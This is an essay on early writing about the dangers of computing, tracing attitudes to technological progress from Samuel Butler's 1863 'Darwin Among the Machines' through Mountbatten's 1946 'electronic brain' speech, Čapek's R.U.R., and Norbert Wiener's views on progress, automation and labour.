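# Attitudes toward technological progress in early writing on the dangers of computing

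## What counts as early writing on the dangers of computing?

Between the 1940s and the 1980s, mathematicians, engineers, economists and social critics wrote about the harm that computers and automatic machinery might do. Some worried about jobs, others about privacy or political freedom, and a few about whether people could keep control of machines cleverer than themselves. Their essays, lectures, books and official reports make up the early literature on the dangers of computing. It also includes the replies to these works, because writers often show their attitude to technological progress most clearly when they disagree with each other.

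The opening date is easy to justify. The US Army presented ENIAC, the first large electronic computer the public heard about, in February 1946, and *Public Computing Intellectuals in the Age of AI Crisis* (Connolly, 2024) traces a continuous "shadow" of concern back to that event. The closing date is less definite. In the 1980s, the same worries became the subject of textbooks and a small academic specialty, computer ethics, while computers moved from central computing rooms to desks. A few older texts count as forerunners. The earliest is an 1863 essay in which the English writer Samuel Butler treated machines as a kind of life that might one day supplant humankind.

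The writers fall into four rough groups:

- Computer scientists and mathematicians wrote from inside the subject, among them Norbert Wiener and Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT and the British mathematician Alan Turing.
- Labour and policy writers asked what would happen to employment. One of them, Donald Michael, coined the word "cybernation" in 1962 for automation combined with computers.
- Social critics such as the French sociologist Jacques Ellul and the American historian Lewis Mumford saw the computer as one part of a technical order that already ruled too much of life.
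- Writers on privacy and reliability had narrower complaints: how much a record-keeper could learn about a person, and whether anyone should stake lives on a program that might fail. Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, lists privacy, data security and the power that comes from access to information as the ethicists' concerns of the 1960s, when data processing spread through industry and government.

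### Mountbatten's "electronic brain"

On 31 October 1946 Admiral Lord Mountbatten addressed some 450 people at the Savoy Hotel in London as the new president of the British Institution of Radio Engineers. He had been the Allied commander in South East Asia during the war and was a naval wireless specialist by training. The BBC carried the speech live to the forces, then kept its Home Service on air past 11 p.m. to broadcast the recording. The full text is much more interesting than the phrase that made the speech famous, and the Institution published it in *On Coming of Age* (1946).

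Mountbatten sorted electronic devices into those that save labour and those that save thought. The machines of the industrial revolution, he said, had needed a person on the spot to control them. An "electronic brain" would remove that need by receiving and sorting information about the machinery in its charge, then starting whatever action was needed to keep it within people's general directions. This is automation in the full sense, in which machines take over people's work, including supervising and controlling it. He said engineers were also designing machines to exercise choice and judgment, and that one might even play "a rather mediocre game of chess". A desk-sized memory machine, an idea he credited to the American research administrator Vannevar Bush, would hold the contents of a library of millions of volumes.

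Mountbatten thought that the end of routine mental work could free the mind for creative purposes, "theoretically at any rate". He was not sure that people would spend the extra hours listening to the Third Programme, the BBC's new highbrow service, rather than filling in football coupons. He also warned that the industrial revolution had released forces before people had learned to direct them for human benefit, and that if this happened again "only disaster can result". He wanted scientists to take responsibility for the results of their work, but he did not propose building fewer machines or building them later. He welcomed a new government research unit that would match civilian needs to what science could supply.

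Newspapers passed on only part of this. In New Zealand The Press, in *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946), gave its readers the brain, the chess and Mountbatten's reproach to scientists for their "Pontius Pilate attitude". It left out the freed minds, the football coupons and the disaster, and the chess was no longer mediocre. A reader in Christchurch therefore learned that the machines were powerful and that scientists ought to behave better, without the reasoning that joined the two. (Butler's essay of 1863 had appeared in the same newspaper.)

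### Wonder, alarm and reassurance

The first American press coverage of computers mostly expressed wonder. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, collected 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947 and sorted the headlines by the images they used, such as brain, robot, wizard and "mechanical Einstein". None of the headlines she reprints predicts harm. The Boston Post promised "Great Possibilities for Mankind", and the New York Post joked that the machine would not mind the baby yet. Martin argues that such language shaped public attitudes for decades, and she points to surveys between 1963 and 1991 in which a significant number of people still regarded computers as "awesome thinking machines". The link is plausible but weakly supported, because headlines show what editors printed rather than what readers believed, and the first of those surveys came seventeen years after the 1946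 press conference.

Fear is easier to find a little later, in the press of the late 1940s and early 1950s. Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* collects phrases from that coverage: "the monster in control", people reduced to "degenerate serfs", workers as "moronic button-pushers" under an "aristocracy of super-minds". When the pilot model of Turing's ACE computer went on show, one verdict was that it was "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". The essay quotes these lines to make fun of alarm, both then and now, and does not say which papers printed them or how typical they were. They show that the alarm existed, but not that it was the usual reaction.

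The people who built the machines mostly tried to reassure the public. John Mauchly, co-inventor of ENIAC, told the Baltimore Sun that the calculator freed scientists from drudgery and did not replace original thought. In Britain, the physicist Douglas Hartree objected to the term "electronic brain". The Times had run an article headed "An Electronic Brain" on 1 November 1946. Martin attributes this to Hartree's own account of ENIAC in *Nature* three weeks earlier, but the article appeared the morning after the Savoy dinner, so Mountbatten is at least as likely a cause. Hartree wrote to the editor that the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do", a sentence that *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) treats as the start of his long campaign against the term. Gonçalves shows in *Can machines think?* that Hartree's view was more careful than that sentence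 suggests. In his 1949 book, Hartree explained that "brain" would lead a layman to suppose that the equipment could think for itself, when the designer and the operator had to do all the thinking beforehand. But he left open whether someone could build a machine that learned, which he called "a stimulating and exciting question".

Magazines repeated the reassurance, sometimes with a touch of ridicule. The Spectator (1949) marvelled at the speed of EDSAC, the new Cambridge computer, but told readers that the machine was "unable to think". The Spectator (1951) described a decoding program that might appear to learn a language, and remarked that the demonstration might be impressive "until the secret was explained". The program counts how often each letter turns up and checks the most common letters first, so it speeds up after a few sentences, slows down when the language changes, and then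 speeds up again.

Some builders made bolder claims. According to a report reprinted in the South China Morning Post's *Slice of Life*, Maurice Wilkes, who directed the EDSAC project, said in 1947 that his unfinished machine "may even solve economic and philosophical problems too difficult for us". The Wanganui Chronicle's *Mechanical Brain* (1947) shortened this to problems "too complicated for the human mind". So while some engineers corrected an excitable press, others contributed to the excitement.

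### Why one scale is not enough

Early writers on the dangers of computing cannot be ranked on a single scale from optimist to pessimist, because "optimism" covers two expectations that vary separately. Optimism about capability is the expectation that machines will become very powerful, whatever the result. Optimism about outcomes is the expectation that more powerful machines will leave people better off.

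The best single example is *You're Not Very Smart After All*, a 1950 article by the journalist John Kobler in The Saturday Evening Post. It contrasts the views of Howard Aiken, who built Harvard's computers, with those of Norbert Wiener. Aiken said that the machines "can't think any more than a stone". Wiener thought that they could develop conditioned reflexes and learn from experience. He had already given the name cybernetics, from the Greek for "steersman", to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. If the same principles govern both, a claim about machines is also a claim about people, which helps to explain why the argument became so heated. Wiener's view was not a fringe one. A column in Communications of the ACM on the origins of artificial intelligence notes that the modern computer was widely taken for a thinking machine in these years.

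Wiener was thus more optimistic than Aiken about what machines could do, but more pessimistic about the outcomes. He feared that machines would leave the average person with nothing to sell that anyone would pay for, and that greedy individuals or totalitarian governments would use them to rig markets and curtail liberty. The builders, Kobler reported, "do not share these terrors". They expected hundreds of thousands of new jobs and, in time, a happier civilization. Aiken rejected cybernetics altogether, but his scepticism about capability had limits, since he also told Kobler that "the ultimate goal of calculating machines is to design other machines".

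Wilkes thought the machines were highly capable and had high hopes for them. Other serious thinkers considered the machines weak but still saw a real danger. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that no machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet and feel what it had written. Yet he also warned that the idea that people think like machines lent itself to "political dogmas inimical to man's happiness" (quoted in Gonçalves, 2023, *Irony with a Point*). A newspaper remark of November 1946 was similar: the fashion for decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism". Martin attributes the remark to Turing and Gonçalves attributes it to Hartree, who is the more likely speaker because he campaigned against the word "brain". Jefferson, and probably Hartree, thought the harm would come from what people believed about the machine, so it could occur even if the machine never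 improved.

Hartree also shows that someone could have a low opinion of machine thought and still consider the machine important. In the same month he told the Daily Telegraph that its implications were "so vast that we cannot conceive how they will affect our civilisation". In *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Gonçalves describes Hartree's dispute with Turing as a disagreement about what kind of thing the computer was. Hartree saw it as an immensely fast calculator, while Turing saw it as a rival to the human intellect and was telling BBC listeners so by 1951.

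Four questions separate the writers better than one scale does:

1. How capable will machines become?
2. Will people be better off as a result?
3. Can anyone steer the course of the technology, or its effects?
4. Should people hurry it, guide it, slow it or refuse it?

Mountbatten gave these answers to the four questions: very capable; yes, if society prepares; yes; and guide it. A single line quoted from his speech could make him look like either a prophet of doom or a salesman. The first two questions also separate a prediction from a value judgment, a distinction Wiener drew when he wrote about progress.

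The third question involves technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. A determinist can be optimistic or pessimistic about the result. The view combines two claims, that an invention will arrive whatever anyone decides and that its effects will follow whatever anyone decides. Mountbatten more or less accepted the first, since he spoke of the electronic brain as already "upon us", but he flatly rejected the second. Someone who accepts both can still warn people, but only to help them prepare for the effects.

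Much popular writing was determinist in its wording. In March 1950 a Pennsylvania newspaper ran a wire story under the headline "New computor may make people obsolete", which *News Deja Vu* (2024) reprints. The machine was Maddida, the work of a 31-year-old physicist named Floyd Steele, and the story described it as capable of running a complete factory without human aid. The headline presents the machine as acting on people and leaves out the factory owner who would have to buy it. Probably nobody at the newspaper held a theory of technology, but readers encountered this wording long before they encountered any argument for the view it implied.

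The answers to the four questions can vary independently. A writer may think people can steer technology and want it to advance faster, or think it unstoppable and still refuse to take part. Ballatore and Natale, who study the thinking machine as a modern myth, find that the belief that computers will surpass people in every field fed both utopian hopes and fears of unemployment, alienation, surveillance and bureaucratic control.

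### Who is missing from the record

Nearly all of this evidence is in English, and most of it comes from professors at famous universities, government officials and newspaper columnists. Other countries had the argument too. In May 1950 the science editor of the Soviet *Literary Gazette* mocked American "thinking machines" as the capitalist's dream of obedient workers, according to an article reposted by Strategic Study India (2015). Only a few months earlier, Kobler had reported an announcement in *Pravda* that computing machinery was one of the country's two top research priorities. This contrast suggests that the Soviet debate was at least as complicated as the Western one.

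Workers also rarely appear in this writing. Before ENIAC, about 100 human computers, most of them women with college degrees, calculated the US Army's firing tables on desk machines. They were among the first people whose work an electronic computer took over, but none of the headlines Martin reprints mentions them.

Another gap comes from the histories of artificial intelligence, most of which were written by insiders. These usually begin with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which gave the field its name, and treat criticism as the work of two Berkeley philosophers, Hubert Dreyfus from 1965 and John Searle from 1980. Criticism began earlier and came from a much wider range of people. The mathematician Richard Bellman published doubts in 1958, and Dreyfus's brother Stuart did so in 1962, both from within the technical community. In 1961 Mortimer Taube, who had directed research at the Library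 of Congress and succeeded in the data-processing business, published *Computers and Common Sense*, which compared the search for thinking machines to astrology and objected to its cost. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, took the book seriously and set out its central argument in print, that outsiders had a right to criticise the whole enterprise, as critics do in the arts, because the public paid for these expensive machines. Weizenbaum, often described as a lone defector from the field, corresponded with Mumford and shared many of his concerns.

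Connolly's account partly supports this. He finds that some people in computing were wary from its earliest days, Wiener and Weizenbaum being the best known, but that social questions remained a small part of ordinary academic work in the field. Müller adds that nobody has yet written a detailed history of digital ethics, so any estimate of how much early criticism existed, or how many people read it, is provisional. The critics also disagreed with one another. Taube thought the thinking machine was a delusion paid for with public money, while Wiener thought it was coming and would put the average person out of work.

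## What did writers expect of machines before the computer?

*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a survey of stories and speculative essays, found that most writers who discussed machines that could reproduce and evolve between the 1860s and the 1950s thought the process was inevitable. They agreed much less about whether people would gain or lose. Samuel Butler, the first of these writers, was himself inconsistent. Within nine years he described machines as our successors, then as extra limbs, and finally wrote a novel about a country that had got rid of them.

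### Butler's three positions

*The Press* published Samuel Butler's "Darwin Among the Machines" on 13 June 1863 under the signature Cellarius, and *Canterbury Pieces*, a collection of his New Zealand journalism, reprints it. Butler began by congratulating his generation on its machinery. He then argued that machines had developed faster than animals and plants, advancing from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship. He thought machines survived according to their usefulness to people, as animals did through natural selection, and that watches might one day make clocks extinct. He wrote that engineers were also giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would be to them what intellect is to us, and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

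Butler described a comfortable life under the machines that succeeded us. They would need people to feed them, repair them and help them breed, so they would treat us as we treat horses and dogs, and we would probably be better off than in our present wild state. He added that meat-eating had made the lower animals happier, which suggests he was not entirely serious. Near the end, however, he demanded "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. If anyone said this was impossible, he took that as proof that people were already slaves. His argument left no way to object to the proposal, and he probably meant readers to notice this.

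Two years later, back in England, Butler sent the same newspaper "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "a drunken night's study"). He wrote that it was a mistake to treat machines as living things and expect their triumph over mankind, as "a previous correspondent of this paper", Butler himself, had done. He argued instead that machines were limbs that people could put on and take off. An ape that learned to carry a stick had started a process in which tools changed the body and the body enlarged the mind. In Butler's account, an umbrella was an organ, a pocket-book held a man's memory, and a train was a foot that five hundred people could own at once. Without such limbs, he thought, people would long ago have reached their limit, like ants and bees.

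This is the most favourable of the three accounts, because in it an improvement in machinery is also an improvement in human powers. But mechanical limbs cost money, and Butler thought that the widest physical difference between people was now between rich and poor, since a rich man in New Zealand could go to England whenever he liked and a poor man could not. He called the Rothschilds the most astonishing organisms the world had seen. He also said that a man who commanded a thousand horsepower was more highly organised than a man who commanded one, but that this did not make him better.

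In *Erewhon* (1872) Butler gave both theories to characters. The narrator visits a country where a professor's book once persuaded the people to destroy all the machinery of the previous 271 years. He calls the professor's case "reasoning, or unreasoning", and reports that the law treats any new invention as a case of typhus fever, which is one of the worst crimes there.

The professor's case is better than that introduction suggests. In *The Machines*, the part of the novel that quotes his book, he considers the obvious objection that machines must always remain servants because people scrap any that fail to serve them. He replies that machines "serve that they may rule". People prosper by using the best machines, and if they neglect them they fall behind their competitors and may die. Everybody therefore works to improve machinery, although nobody has decided that it should be in charge.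 This argument, probably the strongest in the book, does not require machines to want anything.

The professor is also more moderate than Cellarius. He rules out destroying everything, since without tools, clothes or mechanical knowledge humanity would die out in six weeks. Even giving up steam would be like doubling the population with no extra food. He would have liked to destroy the inventions of the last five hundred years, but settles for three hundred. In the concluding chapter of *The Machines*, he reports his opponents' view that the danger is perhaps ten thousand years off and that slaves with good masters are tolerably happy. He does not try to show that they have miscalculated, but the idea that anything could ever surpass his race horrifies him, and he thinks most people will feel the same.

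One Erewhonian answers the professor by arguing that machines are extra human limbs, though this writer also fears that they might shelter the weak from competition until the human body withered away. The professor wins the argument, and the Erewhonians then wrangle for years over whether to spare a mangle popular with washerwomen. They settle on destroying everything invented in the previous 271 years, a limit that just takes in the mangle. Civil wars follow and nearly ruin the country.

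### How far was Butler joking?

Samuel Butler said that the takeover theory in his novel *Erewhon* was a joke. In a letter to Charles Darwin (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, Darwin Correspondence Project), he called the theory "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". He had put it into the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion could make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler had defended Christianity by comparing it with the workings of nature. Samuel Butler gave the same explanation in the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, without naming his target. There he denied any wish to laugh at Darwin and was surprised that no reviewer had guessed which book his example of the "specious misuse of analogy" was aimed at.

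Samuel Butler was much more serious about his idea that machines are extra human limbs. Although "Lucubratio Ebria" opens with a glass of hot whisky and water, he says in the covering letter, printed with *Darwin among the Machines* in the published selection from his notebooks, that he wrote hardly a sentence without deliberation, and "upon tea, not upon whiskey". In 1901 he recalled that the article had led him to the theory of his book *Life and Habit* (1877), which he still believed to be "quite sound".

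There are reasons to doubt Butler's disclaimers. He wrote the letter to soothe a man he revered and might have offended. He had also rewritten the first article twice, once for a London paper in 1865 and again for the novel, which is a lot of work for something written just for fun. And he liked to argue with himself in public. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter on Tim Taylor's website, Butler published an anonymous dialogue in The Press in late 1862 between a supporter and an opponent of Darwin's theory. A few months later, as "A. M.", he told the same newspaper that the dialogue's author was rash and seemed inexperienced in philosophical argument.

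Butler was least serious about the call for war on machines and most serious about the idea that machines are extra human limbs. It is harder to tell how seriously he meant the remarks about competition and dependence. He gave them to a professor he was making fun of, but people really did spend their lives tending engines, and he mentioned them in both 1863 and 1872. Taylor and Dorin read *Erewhon* more literally, as the work of a man who had come to fear that machines would harm humankind. Yet the fears they quote belong to his characters, and the worry about human degeneracy comes from the Erewhonian who defended machines.

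Later writers often repeated Butler's argument without the humor. E. M. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence, and Turing and Wiener both cited Butler when they wrote about machines getting out of control.

### Disagreements about progress, 1909 to 1935

The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane also knew Samuel Butler's work. In *Daedalus*, a paper he read at Cambridge in 1923, he asked whether science was about to destroy its makers, or whether people would end as parasites on their machines. His own forecast was much more cheerful. He expected windmills to replace coal, chemists to make food, and children to develop outside the womb, but he did not expect these changes to go smoothly. He thought applied science made existing injustices worse until ordinary people could no longer stand them and ended them.

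Bertrand Russell replied in *Icarus* (1924) that he agreed with Haldane about how much science could do, but long experience of statesmen had made him doubt that morals and politics would catch up in time. He argued that science gave rulers more power to do what they already wanted without making them kinder or more self-controlled. He thought the likeliest escape was a world government dominated by a single power such as the United States, and he was not sure that this would be better than the collapse of civilization. Both men had the First World War in mind, and it could be evidence for either side, because it had shown what governments would do with science but had also turned many people against war.

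Forster and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal disagreed in a different way, because they imagined rather similar lives but valued them differently. In Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in private rooms. A worldwide Machine looks after their bodies, which have degenerated, and leaves them free to exchange ideas. Their world ends when the apparatus that repairs the Machine falls into disrepair. The Machine needs neither intelligence nor ambition to do this harm, so the story could trouble even a reader who shared Hartree's low opinion of machine thought.

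In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), Bernal also imagined people living inside a self-repairing shell and giving up their natural bodies. He proposed hollow globes in space, about ten miles across, each with twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants. The globes would recycle their waste, build more globes and eventually spread beyond the solar system. People would replace more and more of their bodies with artificial parts, which Bernal welcomed because "normal man is an evolutionary dead end". He thought the main obstacle was psychological, and he took seriously the "distaste and hatred" that mechanization had already aroused. He allowed that people might in the end prefer a simpler life closer to nature, or that humanity might split into two species, one for each way of living.

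In *R.U.R.* (1920), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, a promise of abundance leads to disaster. The play, which brought the word "robot" into English, is set in a factory that makes artificial workers out of biochemical materials. Domin, the manager, believes robot labour will make goods so cheap that poverty will disappear and nobody will have to work. The whole world buys robots. People stop having children, and governments arm the robots as soldiers. Then one of the factory's scientists gives some of them more human feelings, such as pain and irritability, and they come to despise their masters and revolt.

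The scientist's experiment sets off the revolt, but the revolt is fatal because so much of Domin's promise has already come true. Robots do the work and carry the weapons, and people have made themselves superfluous. Taylor and Dorin point out that the climax depends on the secret formula for the robots' living material, without which the robots cannot make more of themselves. The formula is the only thing the humans could bargain with, and Domin's wife has burned it. When the besieged directors discuss who was to blame, their business manager says that everyone wanted robots and that demand controlled production. Butler's professor had said something similar about steam engines.

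The American science fiction writer John W. Campbell took both sides. In "The Last Evolution" (1932), people and intelligent machines live together peacefully, and human creativity complements machine logic. When invaders arrive from another solar system, the machines design a cleverer machine, which leads to still cleverer ones, until the last drives the invaders off. By then every human is dead, though the last two had consoled themselves that "the children of men still live". In "The Machine" (1935), which Campbell published as Don A. Stuart, a humanlike race on a distant planet builds a thinking machine and sets it to improve itself. The machine meets all their basic needs, and they lose their intelligence and civility and worship it as a god. It finally leaves the planet so that they can learn to look after themselves.

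Critics usually call the first story the hopeful one, although it ends in human extinction and the second does not. The machines mean well in both stories, but the first is hopeful only to a reader who accepts them as humanity's heirs. The second is bleak because comfort has harmed the people who enjoy it. A writer's optimism therefore depends partly on whose future the writer considers.

### Taylor and Dorin's survey

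Taylor and Dorin looked for works about machines that both reproduce and evolve, and found some by surprising writers besides those above. Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, described a learning robot to a Cambridge discussion club around 1867. Its brain was a set of wheels joined by bands, and a band tightened whenever the two wheels it connected moved at the same time, so the robot would learn by association. It might also make slightly varied copies of itself, and natural selection would favour the ones best at finding fuel. The paper stayed unpublished until 1994. George Eliot wrote a dialogue in 1879 that touched on mass unemployment and the decline of mind and body. In S. Fowler Wright's story "Automata" (1929), the machines design their own offspring, which Taylor and Dorin regard as a forerunner of today's idea of the technological singularity.

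The most common theme was the fear that machines would displace people as the dominant intelligent species. Other writers asked whether human bodies would weaken from disuse or gain new powers from artificial parts, and how people would spend their time once machines met their needs. Only Čapek discussed at length the idea that people might control how the machines reproduced. According to Taylor and Dorin, Butler and Bernal thought that such control would probably mean giving up technology altogether. This view is close to technological determinism, but in fiction it is weak evidence of what an author believed, because a story about a machine takeover requires that nobody prevent it.

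Several authors, including Butler, Campbell and Bernal, imagined people and machines cooperating. Taylor and Dorin conclude that none was fully convinced by this outcome, because all of them described less desirable possibilities elsewhere in their work. They allow that Marshall may be an exception, since he was proposing a model of learning and made no real forecast about humankind. Their test is demanding, because a magazine writer may follow a hopeful story with a bleak one after changing his mind, or only because he needs another plot.

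Taylor and Dorin warn of a possible dystopian bias in their sample, most of which was written by young white men. They also searched mainly in English, and their choice of topic probably matters as much as the writers' backgrounds. Their survey covers machines that reproduce and evolve, so it leaves out Isaac Asimov's "Robbie" (1940), in which a robot nursemaid saves a child's life, and the many nineteenth-century utopias in which machinery simply did the work.

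## Did Norbert Wiener believe in technological progress?

Norbert Wiener believed that invention had transformed human life over the previous four centuries and that automatic machinery was about to transform it again. He did not believe this was good in itself, and he doubted it could go on forever. He thought people might gain a great deal from the new machines, but only if they worked out what they wanted from them and stopped valuing one another by market price. His estimate of the chances of this rose and fell between 1947 and his death in 1964, but his basic view changed little.

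Wiener's warnings were partly about his own work. He earned his doctorate at nineteen and taught mathematics at MIT from 1919. During the Second World War he devised a theory of prediction to help anti-aircraft guns hit moving planes. He also developed a statistical theory that gave engineers a rigorous basis for designing communication systems.

### The argument of "Progress and Entropy"

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) explained cybernetics to general readers and considered what it would do to society. He set out his view of progress in the chapter "Progress and Entropy", which he revised for the 1954 edition.

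The chapter begins with the second law of thermodynamics, under which entropy, a measure of disorder, tends to increase in any isolated system. If nothing enters or leaves a box of gas, for instance, its hot and cold regions even out and do not separate again. Wiener thought it highly probable that the whole universe would end like this, at a uniform temperature, with nothing new ever happening.

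The law allows order to increase locally in a system that receives energy from outside. Wiener explained this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature named after the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. The demon watches the molecules in a container of gas and opens a door only for the fast ones, while a second demon at another door lets only the slow ones through. One end gets hotter and the other colder, apparently without using any energy. But the demons need light to see the molecules, and light carries energy. In a sealed container, the light and the gas settle into equilibrium, and the demons can no longer see the molecules. They can work indefinitely only if fresh light keeps arriving from outside, as sunlight does on Earth.

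Order can therefore increase in some places while the universe as a whole runs down. Wiener called these places islands of decreasing entropy, and he thought people could talk about progress only because such islands exist. Living things are examples, and so are machines that use feedback, which means correcting themselves with information about what they have actually done. Elsewhere in the book he gives the example of a lift, whose outer door should open only when the lift has actually arrived. If the door opened merely because someone had called the lift, a passenger could step into an empty shaft.

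Wiener thought the second law of thermodynamics was depressing only to someone who cared more about the universe at large than about the island. He called people "shipwrecked passengers on a doomed planet", but added that human decency does not necessarily vanish in a shipwreck.

This argument depends less on physics than its opening suggests. The heat death of the universe is too remote to bear on whether to build an automatic factory, and Wiener more or less admitted this. He took from physics the idea that order is local, temporary and not guaranteed. Even that may be too gloomy. Steve Heims, a physicist who became a historian of science, pointed out in his 1988 introduction to *The Human Use of Human Beings* that the chemist Ilya Prigogine and his colleagues had since found natural systems that spontaneously move further from equilibrium and become more orderly. Heims thought this would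 turn Wiener's heroic struggle against disorder into something more cooperative. It would not restore the case for faith in progress, though, because an orderly system is not necessarily good for people.

### Progress as fact and progress as value

Wiener divided what he called the worship of progress into two claims. The factual claim is that invention will continue without visible end. The ethical claim is that this unlimited change is "a Good Thing" and guarantees future generations a "Heaven on Earth". A person can accept the factual claim without the ethical one, although Wiener thought many Americans treated them as a single belief. A list of inventions does not show that anyone is better off, so the ethical claim needs a separate argument.

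Wiener was not convinced of the factual claim either. He accepted that invention had advanced at an extraordinary rate, but thought this made the recent past a poor guide to the future. For most of history, tools had hardly changed. The smoothbore musket probably never had much more range than the best longbows, and it was less accurate and slower to fire. A sailor from the ship that took Saint Paul to Malta could have worked on a sailing ship of Joseph Conrad's time. A Babylonian temple administrator could have run an early plantation in the American South without further training in bookkeeping or in handling slaves.

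Then steam engines, telegraphs, electric power, aeroplanes and the atomic bomb arrived within a few generations. Wiener anticipated that economists might call this only a change of degree, and answered that a medicinal dose of strychnine also differs from a fatal one only in degree.

Wiener thought these four centuries were also special because Europeans had found whole continents of unused resources. He compared them to the guests at the Mad Hatter's tea party, who move to a clean place whenever they have finished the food and drink at the last one. When Alice asks what happens when they come back to the beginning, the March Hare changes the subject. According to Heims, the chapter was much longer in the first edition and discussed American dependence on foreign oil, copper and tin, and a possible energy crisis if new inventions did not prevent one.

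Wiener also thought that progress had made people dependent on it. He wrote that nobody could return a New Hampshire farm to the self-sufficiency it had before about 1800, because people had changed their surroundings so much that they now had to change themselves. Butler's professor had made a similar point when he admitted that giving up all machinery would starve the population. Since Wiener thought people could not go back, he had to ask how they could live with what they had made.

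It seemed to Wiener almost as if progress had to end in the decline it was supposed to hold off. But he said that this pessimism was "only conditional upon our blindness and inactivity". If people noticed the new needs that their changed environment created, and the new means of meeting them, civilization might last a long time yet. Blindness and inactivity correspond closely to the two ways feedback can fail in a machine, which may not sense what it has done, or may sense its mistake and do nothing about it. Wiener did not make this comparison explicitly in the passage, but he wrote elsewhere in the book that governments, universities and companies needed the same kind of two-way communication as machines.

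### Why simple faith was weakness

Wiener ends the chapter by claiming that simple faith in progress belongs to "acquiescence and hence to weakness". He meant that people who expect improvement to come by itself have no reason to check whether it is coming or to act if it is not. He compared the average upper-middle-class American to a child who never fully accepts that there is no Santa Claus and spends much of his later life looking for a substitute. He noted that Communists also expected a heaven on earth, but at least they did not think it would arrive without a struggle. He thought it took courage to admit that a civilization, like a person, will eventually die, and to value it anyway.

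Wiener's charge of weakness applies to people who leave progress to take care of itself. It is much less convincing against people who work for progress, as Wiener himself did. Believers in progress are often very active, and inventors and reformers work hard partly because they expect to succeed. Wiener knew about this more vigorous belief, which he associated with the winning of the West, and he had a different answer to it. The frontier had been real, but the census had recorded its end by 1890.

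Wiener judged whether life was getting better by how much chance people had to use their minds, rather than by comfort or output. In the next chapter of the book he compared people with ants. An ant's body leaves it little room to learn, so it loses little by doing one job for life. A human being can spend almost half a lifetime learning. Wiener thought that a society which assigned people fixed functions, as he said fascists wished to do, made the human race run at "much less than half-steam". A machine that takes over a dull task might give people more chance to use their minds, but it might also leave the former worker with no job and no income.

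### Missiles, factories and the unions

Wiener began acting on these views before he wrote the book. In 1946 a researcher at a large aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper that might help with guided missiles. The Atlantic Monthly published his refusal as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He wrote that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing scientific information was not always innocent, and that scientists who worked on weapons ended up giving unlimited power to the people they trusted least. He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians and would not protect Americans. A defender of the programme would probably have replied that the missiles could deter an attack, and Wiener did not explain why they could not.

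Wiener's refusal to give the company his paper was more limited than its reputation suggests. He told the company that it could ask the government for the paper and that, with enough effort, it was bound to get the material. He could protest only "pro forma", but he was glad of the chance to raise the moral issue in public. He also objected to military secrecy, which he thought would kill science if it continued in peacetime. So he wanted scientists to decide for themselves what to share and with whom, not to do less research in general.

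Wiener's best-known remarks on automation come from the introduction to *Cybernetics*, extracted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948). He wrote that the automatic factory had "unbounded possibilities for good and for evil". It would give people a new set of mechanical slaves, which might free humanity from disagreeable work, but he said he did not know whether that would be a good thing. He worried about competition, because anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept the conditions of slave labour. Steam shovels had already made pick-and-shovel labourers not worth hiring at any wage, and he thought computers would do the same to people who made simple, routine decisions.

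Wiener thought the solution was a society based on "human values other than buying or selling". He had already spoken to one or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, an American union federation. They listened sympathetically, but agreed with him that union officials trained in wage disputes were not ready for such broad questions.

Wiener's introduction ends with the sentence that people usually quote, where he wrote in 1947 of "a very slight hope". In context, he was referring only to the hope of some colleagues that cybernetics would improve people's understanding of society, and that this good would outweigh the field's contribution to the concentration of power. He was not estimating the chance that machines would do any good at all, since he had just said that their possibilities for good were unbounded.

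In August 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers. A leading industrial corporation had asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic control mechanisms, and he had declined to advise it. In the *Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he explained that he would have told the company to build a small, cheap, fast computer, connect it to instruments such as photocells and thermometers, let its output turn shafts and other equipment, and feed the results back into the machine. He thought this would "undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees". He guessed that unemployment would become critical in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war called the workers away.

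Wiener offered Reuther a choice. The union could help produce the machines and keep the profits for an organization that served labour, or it could decide that the ideas should be suppressed completely. Wiener would support either policy without payment. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would probably have to look for an honest employer, though he knew of none that was both trustworthy and strong enough to keep control of the invention.

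Although Wiener offered to suppress the new techniques, he had probably not changed his mind about whether this was feasible. He had said in *Cybernetics* that he and his colleagues could not suppress them, and that trying would leave the techniques to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He also warned Reuther that other people would soon have the same ideas. He was probably leaving the decision to the people who stood to lose their jobs.

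Wiener saw no good use for a guided missile, so he simply refused to help. He did see a good use for an automatic factory, so he also tried to find it a better owner. He thought both technologies would probably arrive without him. Like Mountbatten, he more or less believed that inventions were inevitable, but not their effects.

### "The Machine Age"

In the same year, The New York Times asked Wiener for an article on what the ultimate machine age would be like. *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) describes how he wrote a draft, rewrote it when the Sunday editor was dissatisfied, and then gave up. The Times asked him to resend the first draft so it could combine the two, but he was travelling in Mexico and did not think it was worth the trouble. A scholar working on the philosopher Karl Popper found the later draft at MIT in December 2012, and the Times finally printed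 excerpts. MIT's copy of *The Machine Age*, labelled version 3, is eight pages long.

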